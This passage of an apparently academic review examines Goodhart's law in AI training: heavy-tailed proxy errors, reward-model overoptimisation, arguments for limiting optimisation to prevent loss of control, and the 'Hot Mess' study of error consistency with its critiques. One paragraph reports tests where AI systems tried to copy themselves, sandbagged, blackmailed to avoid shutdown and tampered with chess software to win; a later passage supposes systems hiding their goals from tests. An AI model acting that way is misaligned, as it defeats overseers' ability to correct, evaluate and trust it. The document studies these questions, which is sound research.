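where the proxy is the quantity the developer optimises. They represent optimisation as selection: out of many random candidates, keep those whose proxy is in the top share α, and look at the average goal among them. A smaller α means stronger optimisation.

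The outcome depends on the tails of the distributions. In the two examples below, the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and the proxy's correlation with the goal starts at 0.96. In the first, both are normally distributed, and the discrepancy's standard deviation is 0.3 times the goal's. In the second, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy is at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability (0.1/x)³.

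| Candidates kept | Normal discrepancy: average goal (standard deviations above the mean) | Heavy-tailed discrepancy: average goal (from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0.50 |
| top 10% | 1.68 | 0.92 |
| top 1% | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| top 0.1% | 3.23 | 0.72 |
| top 0.01% | 3.79 | 0.61 |
| top one in a million | 4.74 | 0.53 |

When the terms are normally distributed, the goal accounts on average for a fixed share of any proxy score, here 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 92 per cent. Stronger selection therefore always raises the average goal. As selection strengthens, the remaining candidates' proxy scores become nearly equal while their goals still vary, so the correlation between proxy and goal among them falls towards zero, but very slowly.

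With the heavy-tailed discrepancy, the average goal peaks at about 0.92 and then loses almost all of its gain. A candidate with goal g passes a threshold m only if its discrepancy is above m − g. For m above 1.1, the probability of passing is proportional to 1/(m − g)³, and averaging over g gives an average goal of m/(2m − 1). If m is 100, a candidate needs an enormous discrepancy whether g is 0 or 1, so selection depends almost entirely on the discrepancy and the average goal returns to about 0.50, its value before selection.

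Kwa and colleagues proved this for a wide range of independent heavy-tailed discrepancies whose tails are sufficiently heavier than the goal's. They also proved that the goal grows without limit if its distribution has no upper limit and the discrepancy's tail is light enough.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the heavy-tailed case a strong Goodhart's law because the correlation becomes negative among the top candidates. The name can mislead because, although the goal falls from its peak, in this independent case it does not end up lower than it would be without selection.

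### Dependence that makes the goal fall

For the goal to end up below its starting point, the discrepancy must depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, first studied goal and discrepancy terms that are jointly normal but correlated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

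(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

They assume that a is larger than b, which makes a + c positive, so the goal always rises. If the discrepancy varies more than the goal, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal is −0.25m. However, a + c is the covariance between goal and proxy, so this proxy would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start. If all terms are jointly normal, a proxy that helps at first keeps helping.

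In their second example, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and candidates with low goals tend to have large discrepancies. In one version, across all candidates, the discrepancy exceeds x with probability 1/x². The average goal is about 0.001 among candidates with a proxy above 30, and about 0.0001 among those with a proxy above 100. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this fall towards zero, the goal's lowest possible value, a strong Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, its tail is lighter but the average goal falls even faster, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the harm.

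El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the average goal falls to minus infinity. The discrepancy has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. A developer who checked only the average and variance at each level would find nothing wrong. Maier and colleagues include this case in the strong regime without mentioning that it requires the discrepancy to depend on the goal.

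Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy can also limit the goal, even without heavy tails. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with variance 1. The discrepancy is normal with variance 4 if the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest proxy values then come almost entirely from candidates in that middle range. The paper gives the limit of the average goal as 0, but it should be 1, because candidates in that range with goals near 1 need the smallest discrepancy to pass a high threshold. The example still supports the point, because the average goal would grow without limit if the two terms were independent and normal.

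### The tails of real reward models

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso tested two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A chatbot that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1 per cent of its responses would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13.

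These results suggest that the reward models' errors were light-tailed, but 30,000 samples provide little evidence about events rarer than 1 in 30,000, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed errors would also not by themselves explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the responses' quality, so responses that exploit the errors may also be worse for users. Another possible explanation is that the errors of Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails.

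Heavy tails may be more likely if a system changes the environment it works in. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation algorithms whose users gradually come to prefer what they have already seen. The developer's measure underestimated this effect, but its correlation with users' true satisfaction was 0.8. Out of 100,000 algorithms, the one with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

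### From excess risk to a harmful discrepancy

Maier, Maier and David apply this theory both to the gap between objective and goal and to the gap between empirical and population objectives. But a nonzero excess risk does not imply a heavy-tailed discrepancy, because excess risk concerns one trained model, while the tail describes how the discrepancy varies across all the models that training might return.

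If proxy and goal never differ by more than δ for any model, Goodhart's law can do only limited damage:

1. The model with the highest proxy has a goal of at least its proxy minus δ.
2. Its proxy is at least as high as that of the model with the best goal.
3. The proxy of that second model is at least its goal minus δ.

The selected model's value on the goal is therefore within 2δ of the best possible, however strong the optimisation. This guarantee holds even when all three errors and misspecification are present. It is useful only if δ is small, which is hard to establish for a large network.

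The choice of scale also matters. Maier and colleagues turn the loss into a score to maximise, exp(−loss), which cannot exceed 1 if the loss is never negative. The proxy can then exceed the goal by a huge amount only if the goal is hugely negative. Showing that the discrepancy has a heavy upper tail on this scale would require showing that disastrous models are not too rare among those with high scores, and the three errors provide no evidence of this.

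The gap between empirical and population risk sometimes behaves as the argument implies. In the logistic regression studied by Wu and colleagues, for example, training for too long ruins the model. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, stopping early brought no benefit. Both cases involve estimation error, so its presence alone does not determine whether stopping early helps.

### Unknown tails and the default outcome

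Maier and colleagues argue that without a mathematical description of the gaps, we cannot distinguish them from gaps that lead to Goodhart failures. They then call such failures "likely outcomes". This does not follow if the tails really are unknown, because then we cannot rule out the harmless regime either.

A precautionary argument would be stronger. If a loss of control is irreversible, a limit may be justified even if the harmful regime is improbable. Maier and colleagues do not estimate that probability or weigh the expected harm against the benefits lost under a limit, as this argument would require.

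El-Mhamdi and Hoang's claim that developers cannot locate the breaking point is better supported. They suggest a rough rule that developers should not select a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. For a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But correlation is not enough to find the breaking point. In the heavy-tailed example above, the rule gives 30 per cent, while the goal peaks at about the top 8 per cent. In one of their examples, where the goal is heavy-tailed as well, the rule gives 1 in 256, but the harm begins only at about 1 in 4 million.

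It is also unclear how to convert α into an amount of training. A network that labels all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly is about one in 10^50,000 among networks that label images at random, but ordinary among networks trained in the same way. The theory does not determine which group is the right comparison, so a developer cannot use it to decide how many steps to train for.

### What stopping early could achieve

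Stopping early is a source of optimisation error, but it can still improve the result on the goal, because optimisation error concerns only the stated objective, which here is the proxy. In the heavy-tailed example, keeping the top 10 per cent of candidates instead of the top one in a million gives a much lower proxy score but raises the average goal value from 0.53 to 0.92.

This works only if the developer stops near the right point. A developer who doesn't know the breaking point can't determine the size of the safety margin, and a limit strict enough for every possible tail could rule out useful systems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how to choose a stopping point, since the goal is usually impossible to measure. In their numerical results with a log-normal discrepancy, the goal rises, falls and then rises above its first peak, although they caution that these computations may be unreliable.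 In that case, a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the better result.

Restricting the model's capacity is an even less direct remedy. It raises approximation error, but the smaller model class may still contain models that exploit the proxy. Whether the restriction removes the harmful models before the useful ones depends on the task.

Maier and colleagues call a limit the only option in the absence of a more reliable safeguard, but developers can also improve the proxy, for example by combining several measures. An average of heavy-tailed measures is still heavy-tailed, because one extreme error can dominate it, but a median is more robust. If three independent measures each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error above 10, the median has only about a 3 in a million chance. The benefit is smaller if the measures make the same mistakes, as reward models trained on the same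 judgements might.

Another way is to cap the reward, which removes its heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new misspecification. For example, a share-trading system would receive the same reward for a large gain as for an enormous one if both exceeded the cap.

### Instrumental goals

A system can score badly on its real goal without being out of control. To conclude that it is out of control, Maier and colleagues rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. They reason that behaviour that keeps a system running and hard to modify tends to increase its expected score.

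They cite two works that dispute that this is inevitable: David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler. They do not answer either work's objections in detail, but point to a survey that found popular counterarguments to loss-of-control scenarios unconvincing. They make their conclusion conditional on instrumental convergence holding in practice, so the argument gives developers who reject that thesis no reason to expect a loss of control.

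The first step of Maier and colleagues' argument is that training does not produce optimal policies, but one of the mathematical results they cite, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, is about optimal policies. A nearly optimal system might also seek power, but this needs a separate argument, because a system can score only slightly below the optimum on average and still behave very differently in particular situations.

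Supporters of a limit also cite controlled tests in which AI systems have tried to copy themselves elsewhere, deliberately underperformed and used blackmail to avoid being shut down. When researchers told the language models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess program, the models often manipulated the game's software once they inferred that they could not win with legal moves. These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but they do not show that it becomes more common as optimisation increases, which the argument for a limit requires.

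### Whether failures are consistent

To pursue instrumental goals effectively, a system must work towards the same end for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail in this consistent way or more randomly. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. If the correct answer is 10 and a model always answers 12, its squared error of 4 is all bias. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its average squared error is also 4, but all of it is variance. The researchers call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence".

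The version of error-incoherence used for multiple-choice questions is based on logarithmic loss. If a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the next, the average loss is 1.20. Of this, 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 42 per cent.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about an AI system's attitudes to risky behaviour, such as whether it would object to being disconnected. For programming problems, the researchers compared which software tests each solution passed.

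Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that require long reasoning tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. Runs with longer than usual reasoning were much less consistent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, but this trend was noisy. In small transformers trained to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple function step by step, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. This suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

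Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and left bias unchanged. A system that acts in the world can seldom do this, because it usually cannot undo an action and try again. Letting models reason more slightly reduced error-incoherence for most of them.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the fourth and fifth steps of the argument for a limit are less plausible, although accidents can also be serious.

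### Bias and variance in a fixed model

Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling used to generate its answers and, for some tasks, also the examples in the prompt. The usual definition of variance instead requires retraining the model on different data. Their variance therefore does not measure estimation error, and their bias does not measure approximation error.

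For example, the three different wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday are mostly variance. A model that always gave the same wrong date would have only bias, though in both cases the cause could be a fact missing from the training data. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same question has zero variance in this sense, whether its mistakes come from approximation, estimation or optimisation error.

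The split therefore describes how a failure looks from outside and does not identify which of the three errors caused it. It matters to the argument for a limit because that argument holds only if deviations persist from one occasion to the next.

### Objections to the study

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post from February 2026, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it does not measure how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent" although it hardly makes any errors, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly "coherent". RobertM also argues that the paper and its publicity confuse the technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one, and that the experiments do not justify the paper's conclusions about future systems.

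The objection about the ratio is correct, and it matters for rare failures. Suppose a model makes random errors averaging 0.1 on each of 999 questions, and a consistent error of 1 on one other question. Its error-incoherence is 99 per cent, even if the consistent error is the only dangerous one. KataGo's losses to the ring attack were similarly rare in ordinary play, but anyone who knew how to cause them could do so repeatedly.

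An agent can also vary between runs while acting coherently within each one. It might competently pursue one wrong goal on Monday and another on Tuesday, and its variance would be high. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, likewise argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by the length of reasoning, is compatible with other conclusions. The comparison of runs on the same question partly answers this objection. But a model may reason for longer in a particular run because it is already confused, so the comparison does not establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency.

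RobertM adds that the study largely assumes systems do not deliberately hide their goals. A system that did could answer every test question correctly and so add nothing to bias or variance.

The study also provides little evidence about misspecification, because its tasks have clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developer intended. They worry that the second part will dominate in systems with poorly specified objectives, since greater capability should reduce the first part and the variance but leave the second unchanged. Their results therefore weaken the case for expecting a coherent pursuit of wrong goals, but not the concern about optimising a flawed proxy.
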